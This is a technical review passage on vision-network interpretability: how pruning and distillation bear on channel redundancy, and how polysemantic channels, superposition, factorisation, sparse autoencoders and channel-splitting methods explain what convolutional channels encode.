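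### What changes when average accuracy holds

A pruned network can be almost as accurate as the original but make different mistakes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning, gradually removing individual weights during training. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the average.

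Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell to 72.6% and the number of significantly affected classes rose to 637. Accuracy improved on some classes, but the losses were much larger on average than the gains.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. At the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 out of 1,000 classes would appear to change even if pruning had no effect on any of them. Rounding the weights to 16 bits hardly affected accuracy, yet 58 classes appeared to change. The 68 classes that changed when 30% of the weights were removed are therefore weak evidence of an effect from pruning, but the counts of 170 and 637 are far too high to be due to chance.

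They also counted the images, out of 50,000, on which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. There were 2,193 with half the weights removed and 5,136 with 90% removed. Rounding to 16 bits instead of pruning gave 2,019, so most of the changes at 50% may also be chance differences between two groups of networks. The increase at 90% is much more convincing evidence that pruning changes the answers.

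The images affected by pruning tend to be hard to classify. Unpruned networks classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the others. Many of the affected images also showed several objects or had a wrong or inadequate label.

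Removing channels could have a different effect from removing weights, but Nanda and colleagues also found that when a classifier uses only some of a layer's features, most of the drop in accuracy occurs in a few classes. A channel that can be removed with little change in average accuracy may therefore still matter for a rare class or an unusual image. One would have to check each class separately before calling the channel idle.

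### Do the interpretable channels survive?

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes a network easier to understand by removing what it doesn't need. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights of a ResNet-50, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After each round, they labelled the 2,048 channels of the last group of layers by comparing each channel's active regions with human-labelled concepts, much as Bau and colleagues did later. They counted a channel as interpretable if its IoU with some concept was above 5%.

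Pruning had little effect on the number of interpretable channels until only 17% of the weights remained. The number then gradually declined, and accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the channels that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of these had the same label as before, so a little over half of the original labels remained. This may be largely because the pruned and original networks shared a starting point, since the remaining weights were reset to values from early in the same training run. Some channels could also have received the same label by chance, especially if the concept was common.

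The experiment removed no channels, and Frankle and Bau caution that removing whole filters might have a completely different effect. With fewer channels, a network might have to represent several concepts in one channel. If the removed channels were unnecessary, though, a larger share of the remaining channels might be interpretable.

Casper and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by generating images that strongly activate single units in narrow and wide versions of the same networks. The images differed between the two versions, but the narrow networks were not consistently easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) concludes that pruning makes the weights of a vision transformer more modular but not its computation. Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks, but it still seems sensible not to assume that a convolutional network with simpler connections is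 easier to explain.

### Pruning for a few classes

Someone who needs a network to recognise only a few classes could keep just the channels those classes need. This is close to the search for critical channels. If it worked much better than general pruning, that would be evidence that particular channels serve particular classes.

Mittal and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 for 52 ImageNet classes, chosen to match 20 everyday categories such as dogs. They scored each filter by the average size of its gradient on images of these classes, removed the lowest-scoring filters, and fine-tuned the network on the 52 classes alone. The table compares this method with two that ignore which classes matter. An unpruned network trained only on the 52 classes had an accuracy of 87%.

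| Filters chosen by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the 52 classes | 85.7% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Chance | 85.9% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| Size of the filter's weights | 86.7% | 82.3% | 72.9% |

Pruning by the class-specific score did no better than random pruning, and clearly worse when many filters were removed. The network may still have had channels specific to these classes. The score is similar to the averaged gradient that did poorly in Dhamdhere and colleagues' ablation test, and fine-tuning could also have restored what the randomly pruned networks had lost.

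Another experiment shows how much fine-tuning can rebuild. Mittal and colleagues used the network for the 52 classes as the backbone of an object detector, which finds and names objects from 20 everyday categories in photographs. They repeated this with a backbone trained on 52 random classes unrelated to those categories. After fine-tuning, the two detectors performed equally well.

A network pruned to recognize a single class must still reject images of other classes, so the number of channels it needs will depend on what those other classes are. Telling a hognose snake from an airliner probably takes far fewer channels than telling it from other snakes.

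## What does distillation show about redundant channels?

Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a trained network (the teacher). Unlike pruning, which removes channels from a trained network, it leaves the teacher unchanged. Some students have come close to their teacher's accuracy with a small fraction of its parameters, so the teacher evidently had more capacity than it needed. But this doesn't show that any particular channel in the teacher was redundant.

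### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a temperature T to this step:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher's scores for a photo of a cat are 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck.

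| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.17% | 1.80% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The correct label is just "cat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the wrong classes are so small that they hardly affect training, but they matter much more at a temperature of 4.

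The student minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = α · (label loss) + (1 − α) · T² · (teacher loss)

The label loss is the usual cross-entropy, −log of the student's probability for the correct class at T = 1. The teacher loss is −Σᵢ pᵢ(T) · log qᵢ(T), where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they weighted the label loss much less than the teacher loss. The factor T² compensates for the gradients of the teacher loss shrinking in proportion to 1/T².

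Suppose the student's scores for the cat are 8, 0 and 4, with dog and truck swapped. Its label loss is 0.018, the same as the teacher's. The swap raises the teacher loss by 0.07 at T = 1 and by 0.15 at T = 4, which the factor of 16 increases to about 2.5. The student therefore has to learn which classes resemble each other as well as which one is correct.

These probabilities can convey a surprising amount. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network that recognises handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the student's training images. The student at first misclassified many 3s, mainly because its bias for that class was far too low. After they raised the bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. (They chose the new bias on the test images, so this is a little flattering.)

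With all the digits included, a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A student with 800 units per layer made 74, and the same small network trained only on labels made 146. These networks are fully connected, so they have no channels in the sense used here. The label-trained network lacked the dropout and shifted copies of images that helped the teacher, so 800 units per layer might have been enough without distillation.

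### How small can a convolutional student be?

A student can have fewer channels than its teacher but many more parameters. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013), the teacher for CIFAR-10 was a group of four networks, each with three convolutional layers of 128 channels. The student had a single convolutional layer of 128 channels, followed by 30,000 fully connected units. It therefore had a twelfth of the teacher's channels, but about 70 million parameters to the teacher's 8.6 million. Its error was 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for the teacher and 21.8% for a similar network trained on labels. The student also trained on a million extra unlabeled images, so the teacher's probabilities may not account for all of its improvement over the network trained on labels.

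In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), Urban, Geras and colleagues repeated the experiment with students that had no more parameters than the teacher. The teacher was a group of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, which together had 83.4 million parameters and an accuracy of 93.8%. They searched automatically for the best layer widths and training settings for every kind of student, so that a student was less likely to fail only because of poor training. The table shows the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10, with networks trained on labels in the last column.

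| Convolutional layers | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million | 10 million, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best result) | 66.8% | 73.4% | 74.3% | – |
| 1 | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.75% |

Students without convolution did badly at every size. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million, so extra width is a poor substitute for depth. But students with three or four convolutional layers did nearly as well as the teacher, which had eight.

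The four-layer student with 10 million parameters came within 1.2 points of its teacher, a group of networks with 83.4 million parameters in total. But one of the networks that Urban and colleagues trained on labels reached 92.8% accuracy with only 2.5 million parameters. So most of the teacher's parameters were unnecessary for this level of accuracy, and one could have found this out without distillation.

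Part of the benefit of distillation doesn't depend on a larger teacher. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with soft labels based on the network's own earlier mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.9%, more than a third of the way to the 78.5% of a normally trained ResNet-50. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, also attributes some of the benefit to regularisation, meaning that soft labels make a network less likely to overfit. A student that beats a network of the same size trained on labels alone may therefore have learned little that is specific to its teacher.

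### Matching the teacher's channels as well

The student can also learn from the teacher's intermediate channels. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, picked a middle layer in each network and first trained the student up to that layer to minimise

½ · ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here u(x) and v(x) are the activations of the teacher's and student's channels on image x. The student usually has fewer channels, so the two can't be compared directly. The function r, a small extra convolution trained along with the student, predicts the teacher's activations from the student's. After this stage, the whole student is trained on labels and the teacher's probabilities.

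The CIFAR-10 teacher had about 9 million parameters, convolutional layers of 96, 192 and 192 channels, and an accuracy of 90.2%. A student with 36 times fewer parameters reached 89.0%, and one with 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6%, better than the teacher. The students were much narrower but also deeper. In a related experiment, a student with the same number of layers and the same limit on computation as the smallest one had nine convolutional layers of 16 to 64 channels, or 304 channels in total. The teacher had 480, so the number of channels fell much less than the number of parameters.

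Training the student to match the teacher's middle layer helped somewhat. On handwritten digits, a student with a twelfth of the teacher's parameters had an error of 1.9% when trained on labels alone, 0.65% when also trained on the teacher's probabilities, and 0.51% with the middle layer matched as well. The teacher's error was 0.55%.

The quality of this match could reveal more about the teacher's redundancy than the student's accuracy does. If 64 student channels perfectly predicted all 192 of the teacher's channels at each position, then 64 numbers per position would be enough to reconstruct them, and the layer as a whole would be highly redundant. But r mixes all the student's channels together, so even a perfect match wouldn't identify 64 teacher channels worth keeping. We also can't infer a close match from a student's good accuracy. Romero and colleagues suggested comparing the redundancy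 of the teacher's filters with that of the student's, but left this for future work.

### What a narrow student proves

If a student with 64 channels per layer is as accurate as a teacher with 192, then a network of the student's depth needs at most 64 channels per layer to reach that accuracy. This doesn't imply that any of the teacher's channels were idle.

In the earlier example with duplicated channels and b = 100, the task needs only two channels, but the four-channel teacher depends on all four. The original two-channel network would be a perfect student, since it gives the same output as the teacher on every image. Yet removing any single channel from the teacher changes its output of 5 by at least 49.5.

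A perfect student also needn't compute its outputs the way its teacher does. Suppose the output is the larger of two nonnegative inputs, x₁ and x₂. A teacher can compute it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with one channel for each term, and a student as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs of 3 and 1, the teacher's channels have activations 3 and 0, the student's have 1 and 2, and both networks output 3. The two networks give the same output for every input but have no channel in common, so an explanation of the student's output in terms of its channels would be wrong about the teacher.

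### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

In practice, students are far from perfect copies of their teachers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) distinguish a student's accuracy on new images from its fidelity, the share of images on which it gives the same answer as its teacher. They distilled groups of five ResNet-56 networks into a single ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and tried many ways of altering the training images. The highest fidelity on test images was 86%.

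A student's agreement with its teacher overstates how much it copied, because two accurate networks must often agree anyway. If one network is right on 75% of images and another on 95%, they agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did.

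Too few channels can't be the main reason for the low fidelity, since fidelity was also low when the student had the same architecture as the teacher. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on only 77% of test images. Even after 5,000 passes through the training images, it agreed with the teacher on only 83% of them. But when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% teacher's weights and 62.5% random values, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%, so the student could represent the teacher's function even though ordinary training didn't find it.

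Distillation can therefore show that a given width is enough, but not that a width is too small, because a narrow student that fails may simply have trained badly. Bad training could also explain the failures of the shallow students of Urban and colleagues, although their careful search for good settings makes that less likely.

It is less clear whether closer copying makes a student more accurate. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56, adding artificial images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered test accuracy. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when teacher and student shared an architecture, students with higher fidelity gained more accuracy from distillation, across several datasets and training-set sizes. Fidelity again fell short of 100% in every case.

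### What passes from teacher to student

A student can resemble its teacher in other ways, even if their answers often differ. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colours, so it learned to ignore colour changes. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using only photographs with normal colours. The teacher gave the same answer to a photograph and its recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. The student did so 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. The effect was much smaller when the teacher had trained on normal colours, so most of it came from the teacher's training on altered colours rather than from distillation in general.

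The student also tended to base its answers on the same regions of a photograph as the teacher. Adversarial images designed to fool the teacher fooled distilled students between 48% and 52% of the time, compared with 44.2% for an undistilled student. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network had about the same effect on distilled and undistilled students. Distillation can also pass on a teacher's flaws. One student had classified faces about equally well across races, but its accuracy differed more between races after it learned from a biased teacher.

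Ojha and colleagues agree with the earlier finding that distilled students match their teacher's answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely more often than undistilled ones do. The difference was larger on unfamiliar images. On drawings that showed only edges, some distillation methods raised agreement from 12% to 30% or more. Agreement has more room to rise on such images, because separately trained networks already agree on at least 75% of ordinary photographs.

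These results make it more likely that teacher and student use similar features, but they don't show that the student has similar channels. Insensitivity to colour, for example, could come from one channel that responds to shape or from a pattern of activity across a hundred channels.

### Comparing the features directly

To compare learned features, Kang and Kim trained 20 ResNet-152 teachers, 20 distilled ResNet-18 students and 20 undistilled ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. They reduced each network's features just before the output layer to the top 50 principal components. They then grouped correlated components from different networks and counted each group as one feature.

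The students and teachers shared 170 features, while the undistilled networks and teachers shared 96. The students used 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the undistilled networks used 71. Distillation evidently made the students' features more like the teachers'. However, each feature is a direction that can involve every channel in the layer, so the overlap could be large even if no single channel in a student matched one in a teacher.

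Other studies also compare teachers and students more broadly than channel by channel. Stanton and colleagues compared whole stages of their ResNet-20 teachers and students, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only in rotation and scale. The similarity was between 0.89 and 0.94, although teachers and students predicted the same class for only 77% of test images. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) compares the image regions that networks rely on, and concludes that students learn new features as well as copying their teacher's. A limited search found no study that matches a teacher's channels with its student's one by one.

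Such a study would need to match the channels by their responses, as for any two separately trained networks, because a student doesn't inherit its teacher's channels. The student's filters usually start from random values, so its channel 150 has no special connection to channel 150 in the teacher. A pruned network does keep some of the original's channels, so an experimenter can test them before any fine-tuning. Distillation can show that a task needs fewer channels than the teacher has, but to find out which of the teacher's channels mattered, someone has to remove them from the teacher.

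## What if features are spread over many channels?

The effect of removing a channel is easiest to interpret if the channel responds to only one feature. But a channel often responds to several, and a feature can involve many channels. Some researchers therefore look for other units of explanation, either directions that combine several channels or parts of a channel that have their own inputs.

### Three properties that often occur together

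In a *distributed representation*, each feature is a pattern over many channels and each channel takes part in many features. A *polysemantic* channel responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition* means that a layer stores more features than it has channels, in overlapping directions.

A layer can have the first two properties without the third. Suppose that two unrelated features have strengths a and b, and that two channels compute

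h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b

Both features are spread over both channels, so both channels are polysemantic. The next layer can still recover the two features exactly, because a = (2h₁ − h₂)/3 and b = (2h₂ − h₁)/3. Adding a third feature to the same two channels would create superposition, and no readout could then recover all three strengths in every case. Superposition is almost the opposite of linear redundancy, in which a layer has more channels than independent directions.

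In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) name two possible causes of polysemantic channels: there may be no reason for a network's features to line up with its channels, or the network may have more features than channels (superposition). A polysemantic channel is therefore not proof of superposition. Their main example is channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes polysemantic units to superposition but calls it a hypothesised mechanism.

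### Six features on four channels

A layer with four channels can store six features if each feature switches on a different pair of channels. Call the features 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34, after their channels. A feature that is present sets both of its channels to 1, and all other channels stay at 0. The next layer reads out the feature on channels i and j with

rᵢⱼ = ReLU(hᵢ + hⱼ − 1)

If only feature 12 is present, the activations are 1, 1, 0, 0. Its readout is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The readout of feature 13, which shares channel 1, is ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the other four are also 0. The readouts are just as accurate when any other single feature is present alone.

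If features 12 and 34 are both present, all four channels are at 1 and all six readouts give 1. No other readout could tell which features are present, because features 13 and 24 together, or 14 and 23, would produce the same activations. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror, an example from Hesse and colleagues. If each of the six features independently appears in 1% of images, two or more appear together in only 0.15% of images, but this rises to 34% if each appears in 20%.

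Now suppose that someone wants to explain feature 12. The table shows the readout of whichever feature is present, before and after three interventions.

| Feature present | Intact layer | Channels 1 and 2 removed | Only channels 1 and 2 kept | Direction of feature 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 13, 14, 23 or 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Channels 1 and 2 are necessary for feature 12, because its readout falls to 0 without them. They are also sufficient, because the readout stays at 1 when only they remain, and no other single feature activates it. But they are not specific to feature 12, since removing them also destroys four other features, which a researcher who checked only feature 12 would miss.

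The last column shows the effect of removing a direction instead, by subtracting the average of channels 1 and 2 from both. When feature 12 is present, both channels drop from 1 to 0. When feature 13 is present, channel 1 drops to 0.5 and channel 2 to −0.5, so the readout of 13 is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. Removing the direction is more specific than removing the two channels, but it still reduces the readout of 13 because the directions overlap.

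Sharing is probably less harmful in real layers. Classes in Bau and colleagues' network also shared channels, yet removing the ski-resort channels hardly changed overall accuracy. A class that uses many channels can lose a few of them and still have the highest score.

### How many channels are polysemantic?

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for polysemantic channels among the last 2,048 channels in ResNet-50. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and cropped each one to the part that mattered for the activation. They then compared the crops using CLIP, a separate network that places similar pictures close together, and sorted them into two groups. If the two groups are far apart and each is tightly packed, the channel probably responds to two different things.

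In this test, a few hundred of the 2,048 channels stood out as responding to more than one feature. One of the clearest cases responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Most of the remaining channels looked fairly monosemantic, meaning they responded to one feature.

The count could be too low because the top 100 images can leave out a channel's weaker responses. For example, Oikarinen and Weng's snow channel also responds to dogs, but more weakly.

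It could also be too high, because CLIP can separate pictures that activate the channel for the same reason. For example, CLIP put toy windmills and dog ears in different groups for channel 271, although the channel seems to detect the triangular shapes they share. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Whether a channel counts as detecting one feature or two depends partly on whether the person looking at it can think of a description that covers both.

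### Are single channels special directions?

If features can lie in any direction, a single channel might be no easier to interpret than a random combination of channels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that the images that most activated a random combination of units seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. They judged this by eye, and people are good at finding something in common between a handful of pictures.

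*Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) used human-labelled concepts instead. It found that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, according to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

Zhou and colleagues also ablated random mixtures of channels. To remove one mixture, they applied a random rotation to a layer's channels, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. They did this for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18, and recorded the loss of accuracy on the worst-hit class, as they had for single channels.

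Removing a channel lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but only very slightly. This partly answers the earlier objection that some class will always look badly hit by chance, because the comparison also used the worst-hit class for each random direction.

However, removing a channel could have a larger effect than removing a random direction even if no feature had its own channel. In a layer of 256 channels, removing a random direction takes away an average of 1/256 of a feature's strength, or 0.4%. If the feature is spread evenly over four channels, removing one of them takes away a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that features aren't spread over nearly the whole layer, but it can't distinguish features on one channel from features on four.

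Fong and Vedaldi (2018) addressed this more directly in *Net2Vec* by learning the weighted combination of filters that best detects each concept. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped with several concepts. Like any newly trained classifier, a learned combination can use information that the original network ignores. But together with the rotation results, these findings suggest that each feature usually involves a few channels, rather than one or all of them.

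### What the ReLU does

A ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives a network some reason to put features on single channels. Suppose that two features have strengths a and b between 0 and 1. If each has its own channel, the ReLU changes nothing, because neither value is negative. Now rotate the two channels by 45°, so that they compute

z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2

When a = 0 and b = 1, these are 0.71 and −0.71, and the ReLU turns them into 0.71 and 0. But a = b = 0.5 also gives 0.71 and 0, so the next layer gets the same input whether b is fully present or both features are half present.

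This loss need not push features onto single channels, partly because a bias can prevent it. If both channels have a bias of 1, the values become 1.71 and 0.29, the ReLU doesn't change them, and the next layer can subtract the bias and rotate back. The ReLU favours the channel axes only where it sets negative values to zero.

The other reason is that there may be more features than channels. In the six-feature example, no feature has a channel to itself, and the ReLU in the readout keeps feature 13 from firing when only feature 12 is present. A ReLU can therefore make superposition easier to use.

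Training also affects how much single channels matter. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with 50% dropout on the channels of its last convolutional layer. The network still used ReLUs, but removing a single channel from that layer did much less harm to the class it affected most, and far fewer channels matched a human concept. Evidently, a network that can't rely on any one channel during training learns to spread its information out. Accuracy fell by 2%, and single channels in the layer below became more important to particular classes. Like dropout, adding batch normalisation to all the convolutional layers made single channels less important to particular classes.

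### Finding directions by factorisation

If features are combinations of channels, one way to find them is to look for combinations that recur. Fel, Picard and colleagues do this in *CRAFT* (2023). They pass crops of images from one class through the network and record the activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel. They then look for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

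‖A − U · W‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each row of W is a concept, which assigns a weight to every channel, and U gives the strength of each concept in each crop. A person can then look at the crops in which a concept is strongest. If a concept seems to cover several things, the method can factorise again in an earlier layer. (The contribution modes of CODEC come from a similar step, applied to contributions instead of activations.)

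There are fewer concepts than channels, and each concept can combine channels from the whole layer. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones. In the six-feature example, the six pairs of channels reconstruct every activation perfectly, and so do the four single channels. Without a further requirement, the formula gives no reason to prefer the pairs.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared a related kind of factorisation with the original units of DINOv2, a vision transformer. Three vision-language models compared pairs of image sets, each made up of the images that most activated one unit or direction, and picked the more coherent set. The factorised directions ranked first among 12 methods, and the original units ranked ninth. But the directions captured only 57% of the variance in the activations, and using them in place of the original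 units lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%, so factorisation can produce very clear concepts by leaving out whatever doesn't fit them. In a second transformer, the directions ranked only eighth.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder makes the further requirement explicit, which is that only a few features should be active at once. It approximates the activations x at one position of an image as

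x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many features as channels. Training minimises

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The second term penalises active features, and λ controls how strongly. In the six-feature example, this penalty is lower for pairs of channels than for single channels. If every direction has length 1, feature 12 can be represented by one pair with a strength of √2 (about 1.41) or by two single channels with a strength of 1 each (2 in total).

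The strengths fᵢ don't have to be weighted sums, which allows more precise interventions. The readouts rᵢⱼ in the example are the strengths such an autoencoder would ideally learn. Subtracting r₁₂ from channels 1 and 2 removes feature 12 when it is present and changes nothing when another feature is present alone. This intervention passes the specificity test that the interventions on the channels and on the direction both failed.

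Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The training data were activations at ten positions in each ImageNet image, with strongly activated positions sampled more often. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had channels.

Earlier work had found a family of channels in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different orientation, but some orientations had no matching channel. Some of the autoencoder's features matched the known channels, and others responded to several of the missing orientations. Gorton tested both on artificial curves of known orientation and radius, so the evidence doesn't depend on subjective impressions of a few photographs.

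The autoencoders also helped explain some channels that had been hard to interpret. Channel 44 of the second layer, which researchers had been unable to classify, contributed to features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. Another channel detected boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries.

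Gorton describes these as examples and makes no systematic claim about how common they are. Gorton also didn't remove any features from the network, so the study doesn't show that later layers use the new curve features.

In the later of these layers, InceptionV1 has several parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and many features are spread over several branches. Gorton first trained the autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best, but found this spread after training autoencoders on all branches of a layer together. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers. If this is common, even a search of every direction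 in one layer would miss part of some features.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

A different approach keeps the channel and asks why it is active. When channel 1660 responds to a clock, the signal presumably comes from different channels in the layer below than when it responds to a cauliflower. Dreyer and colleagues use this to split a channel in four steps:

1. Take the 100 images that activate channel k most.
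2. For each image, compute the contribution of every channel i in the layer below, which is its activation times the gradient: Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ.
3. Sort the images into two or more clusters with similar contributions.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" channel, and assign any new image to the nearest cluster.

An older method clusters the images by the activations in channel k's own layer, which reflect everything in the image, including things unrelated to the channel. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon, but a boat or an airplane in an image made its activations differ more than they should from those of the channel's other images. Clustering by contributions avoids this problem. It separated the images better, as measured with CLIP, in all three ResNets tested and for every number of clusters from two to five.

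The virtual channels only label images and don't change the network. Hesse and colleagues instead build the split into the network. They first look for a channel that matters to two classes but receives very different contributions for each. To compare the two average lists of contributions, they use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are in the same proportions. They count a channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, and the clock and cauliflower channel is just under that at 0.47.

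Suppose that, before the ReLU, such a channel computes 2p + 3q + s, where p is a lower channel for clocks, q is one for cauliflowers, and s serves both. The method replaces it with three channels:

- a clock channel, 2p + s
- a cauliflower channel, 3q + s
- a correction, s, which gets a weight of −1

Their weighted sum is (2p + s) + (3q + s) − s = 2p + 3q + s, so the network's output stays the same.

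They applied this to every channel in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer that counted as polysemantic, and tested the results on new images. On images of the first class, the channel meant for that class had 114% of the original channel's activation and the other had −9%. On images of the second class, the channel meant for that class had 125% and the other had −21%. The correction channel was close to zero in both cases. The split clearly separates the two classes, but it requires class labels and handles only two classes at a time.

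Bağcı and colleagues remove both restrictions. Their method, DUNE, clusters the contributions without using labels and divides each incoming weight among subunits, one per cluster. In the example, it could produce 2p + ½s and 3q + ½s, which add up to the original without a correction. It works for fully connected layers and for convolutions with a 1×1 window.

All of these methods explain what activates a channel by splitting its activation into parts, but the layers above receive only the sum. In ResNet-50, channel 1660 responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, and both parts of its activation have the same weight in every class score. A clock therefore raises the cauliflower score as much as a cauliflower that activates the channel equally, and the network has to use other channels to tell them apart.

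Splitting channels also doesn't bring together a feature spread over several of them. In the six-feature example, each of the four channels would split into three parts, giving 12 subunits for six features. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different channels may encode the same concept.

### Do learned features beat channels?

Most comparisons between channels and learned features use transformers. Bağcı and colleagues include one convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Base, and compare its original channels with DUNE and with four kinds of sparse autoencoder. The learned methods have about eight times as many units as there are channels.

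The table shows the rank from the three judges, coherence and predictability. Coherence is how similar the 100 images that activate a unit most are to each other within the network. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's real activations on new images and a prediction based on a single concept. Both are percentages, and higher is better.

| Units | Rank by judges | Coherence | Predictability |
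|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4 | 33.0 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| DUNE subunits | 4 | 32.7 | 18.5 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| Original channels | 6 | 9.9 | 18.2 |

The original channels came last on every measure. Having more units isn't enough to explain this, because splitting the units of DINOv2 at random didn't improve coherence and raised predictability only slightly.

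The margins depend heavily on the measure, though. DUNE's subunits had the highest coherence but were barely more predictable than the original channels, which suggests that they are clear at their highest activations and mixed at lower ones. Predictability was low for every method. Even the best autoencoder features had an average correlation of only 0.33 with a prediction based on one concept, so most of their activity was unexplained.

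The autoencoders reproduced between 74% and 85% of the variance in the network's activations. Replacing the real activations with these reconstructions lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the missing part seems to matter little on average. As with pruning, it could still matter for a few classes. DUNE has no missing part, because its subunits always add up to the original channels.

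### One network, many dictionaries

A trained network has one fixed set of channels, but a researcher can learn many different sets of directions, or dictionaries, from it. Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind of autoencoder on DINOv2 three times, with the same data and settings but different random starting values. For every two runs, they paired up the directions as closely as possible and measured the pairs' average cosine similarity. The average was 87% for the most stable kind of autoencoder, 59% for BatchTopK, and 13% for the simplest kind, which is roughly what pairing two sets of random directions would give in a layer of this size.

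DUNE reached 92%, but its results also depend on settings. The clustering method determines how many subunits each channel gets, and a smaller minimum cluster size produces more of them. The researchers adjusted such settings until DUNE had about as many units as the autoencoders, so the total number of features reflects their choice rather than a property of the network.

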